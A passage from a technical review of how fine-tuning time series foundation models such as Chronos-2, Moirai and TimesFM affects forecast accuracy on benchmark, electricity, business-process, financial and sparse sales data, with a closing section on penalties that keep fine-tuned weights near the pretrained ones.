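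The problem lies in the measure. Because it compares step-to-step changes with the overall spread, it captures how rough a series looks. A pure random walk shows why this differs from unpredictability. Its changes are impossible to forecast, but they accumulate, so over $n$ steps the series wanders much further than it moves in any one step. Its ratio is typically about

$$\sqrt{\frac{6}{n}}.$$

That is about 0.04 for 4,552 values, the length of the exchange-rate training data. The actual exchange rates score 0.05. A weekly sine wave in daily data scores 0.87, although it can be forecast without error.

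Repeating a recent value is hard to beat on smooth, wandering series, and classical methods can learn to do that from very few observations, which probably explains their early wins. The spectral entropy that Jerome and Simon also calculate has a similar weakness. It is low when most of the variation is at a few frequencies, and a random walk has most of its variation at the lowest ones, so the exchange rates get one of the most "predictable" scores in the benchmark.

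The noise ratio does not identify the series that LoRA damages either. The six datasets in the table have ratios between 0.19 and 0.55, while the three datasets with the highest ratios, Hospital, NN5-Daily and M3-Monthly, are all above 1.

### Small, medium and large datasets in GIFT-Eval

Laglil and colleagues kept each collection of series whole. Each of their 95 tests combines a GIFT-Eval dataset, a sampling frequency and a horizon. They sorted the datasets into three equal groups by number of observations. The small group ranges from the weekly transformer readings, with 103 time steps, to daily traffic data with about 118,000 values, while the Hospital dataset falls in the medium group.

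The table gives the MWQL relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | Dataset size | Zero-shot | LoRA | LoRA, 20% of training data | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Small | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.471 | 0.577 |
| Chronos-2 | Medium | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.387 |
| Chronos-2 | Large | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.330 | 0.322 |
| TTM | Small | 0.494 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.492 |
| TTM | Medium | 0.391 | 0.398 | 0.402 | 0.391 |
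| TTM | Large | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.351 | 0.350 |

On small datasets, LoRA raised Chronos-2's error by 13% and full fine-tuning raised it by 36%. LoRA lowered the error by 2% on medium datasets and 3% on large ones. For the much smaller TTM, full fine-tuning left the error about the same or slightly lower, while LoRA raised it by 7% on small datasets. Laglil and colleagues suggest that a compact model does not need the constraint LoRA imposes. That would explain why LoRA didn't help, but not why it raised the error at a learning rate 100 times lower than the one for full fine-tuning.

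Laglil and colleagues write in the abstract that fine-tuning "consistently improves forecasting accuracy over the zero-shot baseline", but their table contradicts this. In the text they make the weaker claim that fine-tuning is generally beneficial, because zero-shot Chronos-2 had the lowest MWQL in only five of 15 groups defined by field and horizon. But that count compares zero-shot forecasting with whichever of three fine-tuning methods did best on the test data in each group. LoRA on all the training data did better than zero-shot forecasting in eight groups, tied in one and did worse in six. Full fine-tuning did better than zero-shot forecasting in three groups and worse in 12.

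The abstract better fits the results of an earlier version of the work, *Modèles de Fondation et Ajustement* (2025), in which Laglil, Devijver and colleagues fully fine-tuned three older models on nearly the same benchmark. MWQL fell for all three models in every dataset size group. On small datasets, it fell from 0.634 to 0.544 for Moirai, from 0.594 to 0.559 for Chronos-Bolt and from 0.593 to 0.591 for TimesFM.

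### Electricity demand and business processes

Fine-tuning also did well in Aliullah, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Time Series Foundation Models for Electrical Load Forecasting*. The data were 84 hourly electricity demand series from countries, regions, cities and individual buildings. The models trained on the first 80% of each series, with about 10% each for validation and testing, and forecast four days ahead from 2,048 hours of context. The table shows how much fine-tuning reduced the mean absolute error relative to peak demand.

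| Level | Moirai, LoRA | Moirai, full | Chronos-2, LoRA | Chronos-2, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 10.7% | 12.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Region | 12.5% | 13.8% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| City | 6.3% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Building | 0.8% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 0.1% |

The LoRA figures for Chronos-2 are too favourable, because at each level they come from whichever of four ranks had the lowest test error. The Moirai figures all use rank 16. Each large training run used only one seed, so differences of a percent or two may be due to chance.

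Aliullah and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on eight series not used in training. LoRA improved Chronos-2's forecasts for six of them. For the other two, both buildings, it raised the error by 7% and 1%, even with the best of the four ranks for each building. The average error fell by 21%, about five times as much as on the series used in training. A few series account for most of this surprisingly large drop. On one local area, the error fell by 55% for Chronos-2 but only 7% for Moirai. One possible reason is that the test years overlap with the training data from other places, which would give the model indirect information about those years.

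Business processes are a harder case. Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting*, started from event logs, which record each step in an organisation's processes. For every pair of steps, they counted how often one directly followed the other each day, and forecast these counts a week ahead. The four logs cover 307 to 726 days and yield 21 to 149 series each. LoRA used rank 2 and three passes over the data. The table gives the mean absolute error for three models on three of the logs.

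| Model | Log | Zero-shot | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, small | BPI2017 (loan applications) | 7.72 | 7.74 | 8.58 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | BPI2019 (purchasing) | 11.85 | 12.10 | 11.60 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | Sepsis (hospital cases) | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| Moirai, small | BPI2017 | 10.24 | 9.62 | 10.21 |
| Moirai, small | BPI2019 | 12.88 | 13.04 | 12.89 |
| Moirai, small | Sepsis | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.088 |
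| Moirai, large | BPI2017 | 9.29 | 8.27 | 9.25 |
| Moirai, large | BPI2019 | 12.30 | 12.27 | 23.06 |
| Moirai, large | Sepsis | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.114 |

None of the three methods was consistently best. LoRA reduced the large Moirai's error on loan applications by 11%, but made all three models worse on the sepsis log. Full fine-tuning reduced Chronos-Bolt's error on the sepsis log by 13% but raised it on loan applications by 11%. On the purchasing log, full fine-tuning nearly doubled the large Moirai's error but hardly changed the small one's, which suggests that the data alone did not cause the increase. Yu and colleagues conclude that zero-shot forecasting remains a strong default for such data.

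### Step budgets and learning rates

The usual explanation for such losses, that training repeats the same data too many times, is plausible for the small GIFT-Eval datasets, where 4,000 steps can use each training window hundreds of times. It is much less plausible for M4-Weekly. Under Jerome and Simon's rule, each series in their table of losses gets 50 training steps, with one window per step. With a horizon of 13 weeks, those steps contain 650 target values, so each of the 227 training values was a target about three times. The model's error rose by half even though it had little chance to memorise these values.

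A more likely cause is that training took large steps in unreliable directions. Jerome and Simon used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ for LoRA, 50 times AutoGluon's default for Chronos-2. They also computed each gradient from a single window. Averaging over 32 independent windows would have reduced the gradient noise by a factor of nearly six, but Adam takes steps of about the same size either way.

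Results on the large GIFT-Eval datasets also suggest that full fine-tuning does worse because of its learning rate. Many of these datasets contain millions of values, so the 128,000 examples in a Chronos-2 run rarely repeat. Full fine-tuning still raised the error on them by 4%, while LoRA, at a tenth of the learning rate, lowered it by 3%. Updates that damage pretrained knowledge can explain the increase, which can't be due to memorising a few windows.

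In the 2025 experiments, Laglil and colleagues trained Chronos-Bolt with the same limit of 4,000 steps but a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a tenth of the rate they later used for Chronos-2. They also used larger batches, so a full run drew about a million examples, eight times as many as a Chronos-2 run. Every small dataset therefore repeated even more often, but the average error on small datasets fell by 6%. Even at this lower rate, Chronos-Bolt's error on energy data rose by 8% to 12%, depending on the horizon. Laglil and colleagues suspect that the energy data changed between the training and test periods.

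Four of the studies include the largest Moirai. Comparing them shows how much the results of full fine-tuning depend on the settings, although the datasets and model versions also differ.

| Study | Data | Learning rate | Length of training | Result of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome and Simon | Hospital, smallest samples | $10^{-4}$ | 50 steps, one window each | MASE above 20 |
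| Yu and colleagues | BPI2019 | Based on Moirai's published settings | Based on Moirai's published settings | Error up 87% |
| Aliullah and colleagues | 84 electricity series | $10^{-5}$ | Early stopping on validation loss | Error down 9% on average |
| Laglil and colleagues (2025) | Small GIFT-Eval datasets | $10^{-7}$ | Up to 4,000 steps, 64 windows each | Error down 14% |

At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, 4,000 steps can change a weight by at most about 0.0004. Such a small change reduced the error by 14%, so the zero-shot forecasts must have had a systematic error that was easy to correct.

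### Validation and tuning

Of the runs compared here, only the Moirai ones in the electricity study clearly used validation loss to decide when to stop. Jerome and Simon trained for a fixed number of steps, as did Laglil and colleagues. For Chronos-2, Laglil and colleagues used AutoGluon, which leaves validation during fine-tuning off by default. They argue that a fixed budget is realistic because practitioners can't tune every new dataset. A fixed budget is a fair test of what happens without tuning, but practitioners can also, without any tuning, keep a fine-tuned model only if it beats the zero-shot one on recent data.

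Early stopping is not essential for an improvement, since Chronos-2 improved after a fixed 2,000 steps in the electricity study. Validation loss is also not always a reliable signal. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) found cases on energy data where validation loss kept falling while forecast accuracy got worse.

The choice of settings also affects the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Laglil and colleagues conclude that LoRA suits Chronos-2 better, but they ran full fine-tuning at ten times the learning rate. With Moirai in the electricity study, full fine-tuning used the lower rate and was slightly better than LoRA at three levels and equal at the fourth. *Multi-Scale Finetuning for Encoder-based Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports 24 comparisons. LoRA had the lower error in 16 and full fine-tuning in six, but the gap was about 5% or less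 in all but two of the 24. In *SIFT*, where LoRA's settings were chosen on validation data, LoRA is often less accurate than full fine-tuning. These results don't support a general preference for LoRA based on accuracy, but it may still be the safer choice for someone who can't test several learning rates.

### One series or many

Jerome and Simon used data from Hospital and M4-Weekly, as did Laglil and colleagues, but in very different amounts. Averaging the M4-Weekly series leaves 227 training values, while the GIFT-Eval version has 359 series with about 372,000 values in total. LoRA raised the error by 52% on the averaged series. On GIFT-Eval's economic and financial data, which include M4-Weekly, it changed Chronos-2's score only from 0.603 to 0.601. On the healthcare data, which include all 767 Hospital series, it reduced the error by 5%.

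Fine-tuning on many series helps separate shared patterns from noise, in addition to providing more data. A chance rise in one hospital series in March probably does not appear in most of the others, so its effect largely cancels when training averages gradients across them, while the effect of a yearly cycle that the hospitals share remains. In a single series, only repetition over the years distinguishes the two, and a short history contains few repetitions.

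Averaging before training also cancels some of the noise, so using the single series changes the noise level as well as the amount of data. The average may be much smoother than any of its members. Jerome and Simon's results are therefore most relevant to someone with one aggregate series, such as total monthly sales. A retailer with short histories for 700 products is closer to the GIFT-Eval case.

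### Short test periods

The shortest series have only one or two test windows, so their scores are imprecise. If 12 forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of their mean absolute value is about 22% of that value. Errors within one forecast are usually positively correlated, so the true uncertainty is larger. Comparing two models over the same 12 months is more precise because they make many of the same errors, but a 10% difference could still easily be due to chance. Repeating the training with three seeds does not reduce this uncertainty, since every run is tested on the same period.

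Short test periods do not explain the overall pattern well, however. The chance variation they introduce should make fine-tuning look better than the zero-shot model about as often as it makes it look worse. In Jerome and Simon's study, LoRA changed the error by more than 5% on 14 datasets and raised it on 11 of them. If rises and falls were equally likely and the datasets independent, 11 or more rises would occur only about 3% of the time.

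Many of the small GIFT-Eval datasets also have between one and three test windows, though often for several variables or series at once. Full fine-tuning made Chronos-2 worse in six of the seven fields, all except transport, so here too the losses are too widespread to attribute to one unlucky period.

### How good the model already was

Fine-tuning has less to correct in a model that already forecasts well. In the electricity study, Chronos-2 started with lower errors than Moirai and gained less on average. On the small GIFT-Eval datasets, the three older models started between 0.593 and 0.634 and improved, while Chronos-2 started at 0.423 and got worse. Training settings also differed between the models in both cases, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of starting accuracy.

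Jerome and Simon's benchmark has 14 series with fewer than 700 training values. These allow a cleaner comparison, because LoRA used the same learning rate and number of steps on all of them. On eight of the series, the best zero-shot MASE was below 0.75, and LoRA raised the error by 10% or more on five of those eight. On the other six, where the best zero-shot MASE was above 1.2, LoRA raised the error that much on only one. This would happen if fine-tuning disturbed all the forecasts by a similar amount, since the same disturbance is a larger share of a small error.

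Obermeier and colleagues found that fine-tuning Chronos-2 improved forecasts on 16 of 54 energy datasets, mainly those with the highest zero-shot errors. The benefit was not correlated with dataset length. On some of the easiest series, such as total demand over a large area, the fine-tuned model's predicted ranges contained far too few of the outcomes, which is consistent with overfitting.

Switching to a better model often helps more than fine-tuning an older one. On the small GIFT-Eval datasets, the best fine-tuned older model scored 0.544, well behind zero-shot Chronos-2 at 0.423. On the eight withheld electricity series, Moirai with LoRA had an average error of 0.0650, compared with 0.0636 for zero-shot Chronos-2. On loan applications, LoRA lowered the large Moirai's score to 8.27, but its successor, Moirai 2.0, scored 6.87 zero-shot. The advantage disappears on the large GIFT-Eval datasets,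 where fully fine-tuned Chronos-Bolt scored 0.309 and zero-shot Chronos-2 scored 0.310, although Chronos-Bolt had seen some of the benchmark's data in pretraining.

### Limits of the data and faults in the recipe

A shortage of data can make fine-tuning useless, but it doesn't have to make the model much less accurate than zero-shot. Leaving the weights unchanged gives the zero-shot error, and a small enough update changes that error only slightly. If accuracy does fall sharply, training moved the model further than the data justified, and the procedure failed to reject the result.

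By this standard, the failures on Hospital and the purchasing log were mostly due to the recipe, since nothing about either dataset made even a doubling of the error unavoidable. The recipe was also mostly to blame when full fine-tuning of Chronos-2 failed on the large GIFT-Eval datasets, which had plenty of data. The same is probably true of the 52% loss on M4-Weekly, where the learning rate was high and each step used a single window. However, no classical method beat the zero-shot forecast on that series, so a better recipe might only have matched it.

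The electricity study gives the clearest sign of a limit in the data. The same procedure reduced Moirai's error by more than 10% for countries and regions but by only 0.8% for buildings, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Aliullah and colleagues point out that past demand and temperature do not show who is in a building or which equipment is running. More training on the same inputs can't supply that information. The limit is not absolute, because LoRA reduced Chronos-2's error on buildings by 4.6%, though with a rank chosen on the test data.

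The 13% loss from LoRA on small GIFT-Eval datasets is harder to classify. Laglil and colleagues used AutoGluon's default learning rate for Chronos-2, so the steps were not unusually large, but they trained for four times the default number of steps. Training on only a fifth of the data gave a slightly lower error (0.471 instead of 0.477), a difference within the variation between seeds. If a lack of data were the whole cause, the error should have risen. Fine-tuning on the same small datasets with fewer steps and several learning rates would show whether LoRA can improve Chronos-2 on them.

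## Fine-tuning on financial data and other series with little signal

In the electricity study, fine-tuning helped least on buildings, where the model's inputs left out much of what drives demand. Daily stock returns, the percentage changes in price from one day to the next, are even harder to forecast. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, note that published models typically explain less than 1% of the variance in these returns. Because fine-tuning can improve the forecasts so little, a small estimation error is enough to make it harmful.

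### What a 1% signal allows

Suppose that returns have variance $\sigma^2$ and that a perfect model would explain 1% of it. Its expected squared error is $0.99\,\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for always forecasting the mean. A fine-tuned model that finds the right pattern but adds estimation error of $0.02\,\sigma^2$ has a total error of

$$0.99\,\sigma^2 + 0.02\,\sigma^2 = 1.01\,\sigma^2,$$

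which is worse than forecasting the mean. By the earlier formula $s^2k/n$, estimating eight parameters from 400 independent daily returns adds about that much error. Breaking even takes about 800 returns, or just over three years of trading. Shrinking the correction to a third of its size is the best choice here, but it lowers the error only to $0.997\,\sigma^2$.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has found such a signal. The perfect model's advantage in squared error averages $0.01\,\sigma^2$ per return, with a standard deviation of about $0.2\,\sigma^2$. The average advantage reaches two standard errors only after about 1,600 returns, which is more than six years of daily data for one stock. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed, the perfect model predicts the direction correctly on only 53% of days.

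### Why prices look easy to forecast

Prices give a different impression. If a stock closes at \$100 and typically moves by 1% a day, a forecast of \$100 for tomorrow will usually be within a dollar or so of the actual price. A chart of such forecasts and the actual prices shows two nearly identical lines, with the forecasts one day behind.

The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by that of a baseline. If the baseline is the average price over the test period and prices follow a random walk of $n$ steps, predicting that each price will equal the previous one gives an $R^2$ of about $1 - 6/n$, or 99.4% over 1,000 days. A forecast with typical errors twice as large would still score 97.6%. Both scores are high because prices move far from their average, which makes the average a weak baseline.

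Because the last price is known, the error in a forecast log price equals the error in the forecast log return over the same horizon. The $R^2$ values differ only because the baselines differ. Measured against a forecast of no change, using the last price as the forecast gives an $R^2$ of 0%, and a forecast with twice that error has an $R^2$ of −300%. A study of price forecasts therefore needs to compare them with the last price, or equivalently compare return forecasts with zero.

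### TimesFM fine-tuned on prices in 2024

In *Financial Fine-tuning a Large Time Series Model*, Fu, Hirano and Imajo (2024) continued training all the weights of the original TimesFM on market prices. Their table of training data lists about 82 million values, cut into pieces of 640 steps. Hourly cryptocurrency prices make up 62% of the values, and most of the rest are hourly and daily stock prices.

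On raw prices, squared error gives expensive assets far more weight than cheap ones, and a crash in a high-priced stock can make training fail. Fu and colleagues therefore took logarithms of the prices, so that the loss depends on percentage changes. To reduce overfitting, they also masked a random part of each piece, so that the model saw contexts of 128 to 512 steps with different start and end points. The masking varies the contexts but adds no new prices.

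The training loss levelled off at around 70% of its starting value. Training past 100 epochs or raising the learning rate produced early signs of overfitting. The 30% reduction is hard to interpret because the baseline, the original TimesFM, was worse than chance at predicting price direction at four of seven horizons. Fine-tuning could have achieved part of the improvement just by moving the forecasts closer to the last price.

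The validation loss was not a strong check either. The validation set was a random quarter of the data from before 2023, and prices in the same market tend to move together, so a model that has memorised a crash in one stock can predict the same crash in another. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their split can reward memorisation.

The test on data from 2023 onward is more informative. The fine-tuned model predicted direction better than chance at all seven horizons, from 2 to 128 steps. Fu and colleagues also simulated trading with a strategy designed to cancel out market movements. The table gives results for the 128-day horizon. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, scaled to a year. The break-even cost is the trading cost that would reduce the profit to zero. AR(1) is an autoregressive model that uses only the latest change.

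| Market | Sharpe, original TimesFM | Sharpe, fine-tuned | Sharpe, AR(1) | Break-even cost, fine-tuned | Break-even cost, AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 stocks | 0.42 | 1.68 | 1.58 | 0.60% | 0.34% |
| TOPIX 500 stocks (Japan) | −1.75 | 1.06 | −0.82 | 0.14% | −0.18% |
| Currencies | −0.04 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.08% | 0.27% |
| Cryptocurrencies, daily | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.44% | 0.88% |

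Fine-tuning improved on the original model in every market, but Fu and colleagues could not establish a consistent advantage over AR(1). The test covers less than two years, so the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is at least 0.7 even if daily returns are independent, and the difference between Sharpe ratios of 1.68 and 1.58 is well within that error. The 128-day horizon was also the best of seven on S&P 500 stocks, and the other six had Sharpe ratios between −0.48 and 1.29. At the two-day horizon, a trading cost of 0.003% would have removed the profit.

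### Daily returns across thousands of stocks

The largest later comparison is *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* by Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025, revised November 2026). They forecast next-day returns for US stocks from 2001 to 2023, retraining every year on earlier data only. By the last year, the US training set contained 131 million returns. They used pretrained models zero-shot, fully fine-tuned them with the developers' recommended settings, and trained smaller versions from random weights on financial returns.

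The table compares these models with CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. $R^2$ is measured against a forecast of zero return. The Sharpe ratios, before trading costs, are for a portfolio that each day buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bets against the tenth with the lowest.

| Model | $R^2$, 21-day context | $R^2$, 252-day context | Sharpe, 21-day context | Sharpe, 252-day context |
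|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.04% | −0.03% | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −23.84% | −2.49% | −2.52 | 1.30 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −2.30% | −1.85% | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −1.43% | −0.65% | 2.56 | 4.89 |
| TimesFM 2, zero-shot | −11.81% | −3.86% | −3.61 | −0.89 |
| TimesFM 2, fine-tuned | −562.05% | −175.47% | −1.67 | −0.38 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | −16.32% | −13.53% | 1.23 | 3.47 |

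None of these models beat a forecast of zero on squared error, and the fine-tuned TimesFM 2 did far worse than the rest. If forecasts are unrelated to returns, $R^2$ is minus the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the returns. An $R^2$ of −175% would then mean that the standard deviation of the forecasts was about a third larger than that of the returns. The reported $R^2$ values are averages of yearly scores, so a few very bad years may dominate them.

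A lack of data can't explain this failure, because 131 million returns should be enough for a model to learn at least that forecasts near zero are better. The settings are a more likely cause, since Rahimikia and colleagues did not adjust them for returns. Adding data from other countries to the fine-tuning set greatly improved TimesFM 2's $R^2$, but did not consistently improve portfolios across models.

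The models trained from scratch produced much better portfolios than the fine-tuned ones, so the financial data contained something these architectures could learn. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models also differ in size. The zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of Chronos have 710 million parameters, while the version trained from scratch has 46 million.

The high Sharpe ratios also don't mean that anyone could have earned these returns. With a 252-day context, CatBoost's ratio was 13.24 among the smallest quarter of companies, whose stocks are expensive to trade, and 0.29 among the largest. A daily charge of 0.2% on all positions lowers CatBoost's overall ratio from 6.72 to −0.60 and that of Chronos trained from scratch from 4.89 to −2.44. This charge is harsh because it also applies to positions carried over from the previous day.

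On individual stocks, pretrained models can look better than they are because they are compared with weak models. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin compared six zero-shot models with five neural networks trained from scratch on the returns of five large US companies, over a 20-day horizon. The pretrained models did better in eight of ten comparisons, but improved on a forecast of zero by only about 0.1%. The improvement was statistically significant only for Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Google. Thirty tests at the 5% level, one for each model and company, would produce one or two significant results by chance.

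### A lower loss without a better forecast

With a 252-day context, fine-tuning Chronos raised its $R^2$ from −2.49% to −1.85% but lowered its Sharpe ratio from 1.30 to 0.07. The two scores can move in opposite directions because $R^2$ depends on the size of each forecast, while the portfolio used to calculate the Sharpe ratio depends only on which stocks rank highest and lowest.

Suppose a model finds the true 1% signal exactly but makes every forecast ten times too large. Its squared error is $0.99\,\sigma^2 + 9^2 \times 0.01\,\sigma^2 = 1.80\,\sigma^2$, so its $R^2$ is −80%, yet it ranks stocks perfectly. Forecasting zero for every stock gives a much better $R^2$ of 0% but provides no ranking. Toto, another pretrained model that Rahimikia and colleagues used zero-shot, showed a similar pattern. With a 512-day context, its $R^2$ was −111%, but its Sharpe ratio of 6.10 was close to CatBoost's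 6.39. Fine-tuning can reduce the loss by shrinking all forecasts, and can lose the ranking in the process.

The training loss can also measure performance on a different task from the one the user cares about. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Volatility-Clustering Adaptation for Financial Time Series*, fine-tuned Kronos, a model pretrained on market data, to predict the next step from the true history. In use, Kronos predicts many steps ahead, basing each step on its own earlier predictions. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual price paths still fell on all three datasets, by an average of 6% and 4% on two sets of Chinese stocks and 22% on cryptocurrencies. The drop on cryptocurrencies was small in absolute terms because the original correlation was only about 0.05.

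Nguyen and colleagues then added a penalty that makes generated paths reproduce the tendency of large market moves to follow large moves. On a combined score for price paths and variance, the fine-tuned model scored 0.9% worse than the original Kronos on one set of stocks, the same on the other and 3.9% better on cryptocurrencies. Even with a loss designed for finance, fine-tuning therefore did not improve the score on either set of stocks.

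More history did not always help. For forecasts 32 steps ahead, training on a tenth of the data, chosen for volatility similar to the test period, worked better than training on all of it. For forecasts 16 steps ahead, however, training on small samples made the model much less accurate than it was originally.

### Volatility

Large price moves cluster in time, so the size of a move is much easier to forecast than its direction. The standard benchmark for daily volatility is HAR, a regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, Brini (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained models on the volatility of thousands of US stocks up to 2020 and tested them on 50 assets from 2022 to January 2026. The table gives each model's average loss divided by that of a logarithmic HAR model, so a value below 1 means the model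 had a lower loss than the benchmark.

| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM, zero-shot | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| TTM, all weights | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.972 |
| TTM, output layers only | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Sundial, zero-shot | 0.997 | 1.028 | 1.066 |
| Sundial, LoRA | 0.997 | 1.068 | 1.062 |
| Sundial, output layers only | 1.045 | 1.020 | 0.971 |

No form of fine-tuning helped at every horizon. Brini attributes most of the changes to forecasts being higher or lower overall, rather than to better tracking of daily volatility. Full fine-tuning also made TTM worse at the two shorter horizons on currencies and futures, which were not in the training data.

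Early stopping did not prevent these losses because it compared only checkpoints from step 1,000 onward. On data from 2021, the validation year, TTM's loss was 53% higher than the pretrained model's after full fine-tuning and 94% higher after training only the output layers. If Brini had included the pretrained weights among the candidates, they would have had the lowest validation loss in three of the four cases and tied in the fourth. The fourth case was Sundial with new output layers, which later had the lowest loss of all at 22 days, a gain the validation loss did not predict.

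The earlier *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2025) found a clearer benefit from fine-tuning. TimesFM outperformed HAR and other standard models after repeated fine-tuning on the most recent data. Brini points out that zero-shot TimesFM did not consistently beat HAR in that study, so TimesFM had more room to improve with fine-tuning than TTM did.

### Economic data and occasional sales

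Macroeconomic series are short as well as noisy. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite a study by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues in which Chronos-2, fine-tuned on a short macroeconomic sample, did worse than the zero-shot model for most combinations of variable and horizon. Guerron-Quintana and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

Carriero and colleagues fitted standard economic models to the short history, generated artificial series from those models, and fine-tuned a one-million-parameter network on the artificial series rather than on the history itself. The network beat a simple autoregression on about 80% of combinations of series and horizon, and matched or beat zero-shot Chronos-2. The real history influences the network only through the economic models, which have far fewer free parameters than a large network.

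Shop sales are often hard to forecast because most days have none. Suppose a product sells five units on 30% of days and none on the rest, with no pattern over time. Forecasting zero every day gives a mean absolute error of 1.5, while forecasting the true average of 1.5 units gives 2.1. A model trained on absolute error will therefore learn to forecast zero, and a shop that follows it will stock nothing. The 0.9 quantile, which is five units, is much more useful for deciding how much to stock.

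Ebrahim and colleagues found the same problem in simulated sales of this kind. A forecast of zero had a MASE of about 0.7, which looks respectable, and TimesFM-3 did no better than the mean and quantiles of past sales. The simulated sales were independent over time, so fine-tuning could at best have taught the model their overall distribution. Epidemic counts can cause a similar problem. In *EpiCastBench* (2026), pretrained forecasters did well overall, but their advantage was less consistent on small datasets with many zeros.

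### When a flat forecast is correct

The forecast that minimises squared error leaves out all unpredictable variation. If only 1% of the variance is predictable, the best forecasts have a standard deviation one tenth that of the outcomes and look like a straight line on a chart. Users often mistake this flatness for a model failure because real series are never that smooth.

Making the forecast vary as much as real returns would make it less accurate. A random draw from the true distribution of returns has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, twice that of forecasting the mean. A good forecast for such a series has a flat median and shows the uncertainty in widely spaced quantiles.

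A flat forecast can also be a fault, since training sometimes gets stuck predicting the mean even when there is more to learn (the "mean-prediction trap"). One check is to regress the outcomes on the forecasts. A slope near 1 means the forecasts vary by the right amount, a slope well above 1 means they are too flat, and a slope below 1 means they vary too much. If a model always forecasts the same value, the slope can't be estimated, and the model has to be compared with another one instead. When the signal accounts for 1% of the variance in outcomes, even a perfect model's slope has a standard error of about 0.5 after 400 observations, so on a short series this check can detect only large errors.

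## Regularisation, pruning and extra data

On a short, noisy series, the best fine-tuned model is usually close to the pretrained one. A low learning rate and early stopping keep it close by limiting how far training can go. Other methods penalise movement away from the pretrained weights, remove parts of the network, alter the training windows or add data from elsewhere. Most of these have extra settings, and a short series leaves little data for choosing them.

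### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* writes the fine-tuned weights as $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta$, the pretrained weights plus a change. The most direct way to limit the change is to add its squared length to the training loss:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Researchers call this the L2-SP penalty, where SP stands for "starting point" and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls every weight toward zero, which gradually erases what the model learned in pretraining, but it has almost no effect at the low learning rates common in fine-tuning. *Multi-Scale Finetuning for Encoder-based Time Series Foundation Models* used a decay of 0.1 with learning rates of $5\times10^{-6}$ or less, which shrinks the weights by at most 0.05% over 1,000 steps.

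Take a model with a single weight, which multiplies a standardised input. Its pretrained value is 1, the true value is 1.2 and the noise variance is 1. Ten independent examples give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.32, and suppose it comes out at 1.5. The training loss is then a constant plus $(\theta-1.5)^2$, and adding $\lambda(\theta-1)^2$ moves the minimum to

$$\theta = \frac{1.5+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

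With $\lambda = 2.5$, the weight becomes 1.14. The extra squared error on new data is the squared distance from 1.2, which is 0.003 with the penalty, 0.09 without it and 0.04 for the pretrained weight. An estimate of 0.9 was just as likely, and would have given a penalised weight of 0.97 with an error of 0.052, slightly worse than the 0.04 with no training. Averaged over the two cases, the error is 0.028 with the penalty and 0.09 without it.

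The best $\lambda$ for this example is 2.5, which is the noise variance divided by $n(\theta_{\text{true}}-\theta_0)^2$. Calculating it requires the true weight, which is unknown. Setting $\lambda$ too high does much less harm than setting it too low by the same factor. The error averaged over all possible samples is 0.029 at $\lambda = 2.5$, 0.034 when $\lambda$ is four times too large, which is still below the pretrained weight's 0.04, and 0.044 when $\lambda$ is four times too small. A strong penalty is therefore the safer choice when there is too little data to tune $\lambda$.

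When a model has many weights, the penalty mainly limits changes in the directions that the data determine poorly, as does a short training run at a low learning rate. In a linear model with $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty keeps 91% of the fitted correction in a direction where the inputs have variance 1 and 9% where they have variance 0.01.

A penalty in the loss for moving away from the pretrained weights has less effect on weights with large, noisy gradients when Adam is the optimizer, because Adam rescales the gradients. Moving every weight a fixed fraction of the way back to its pretrained value after each step avoids this. LoRA needs no separate penalty. The adapter's product $BA$ starts at zero, so ordinary weight decay on $A$ and $B$ already pulls the model toward its pretrained forecasts.

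### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

A user can also fine-tune without a penalty and go part of the way back afterwards:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

With one weight, this gives the same result as L2-SP, with $\lambda = 2.5$ corresponding to $w = 0.29$. With many weights, it is less selective because it keeps the same fraction of the correction in every direction, including those where the correction is mostly noise. It is unrelated to smoothed full fine-tuning, which blends in random weights before training.

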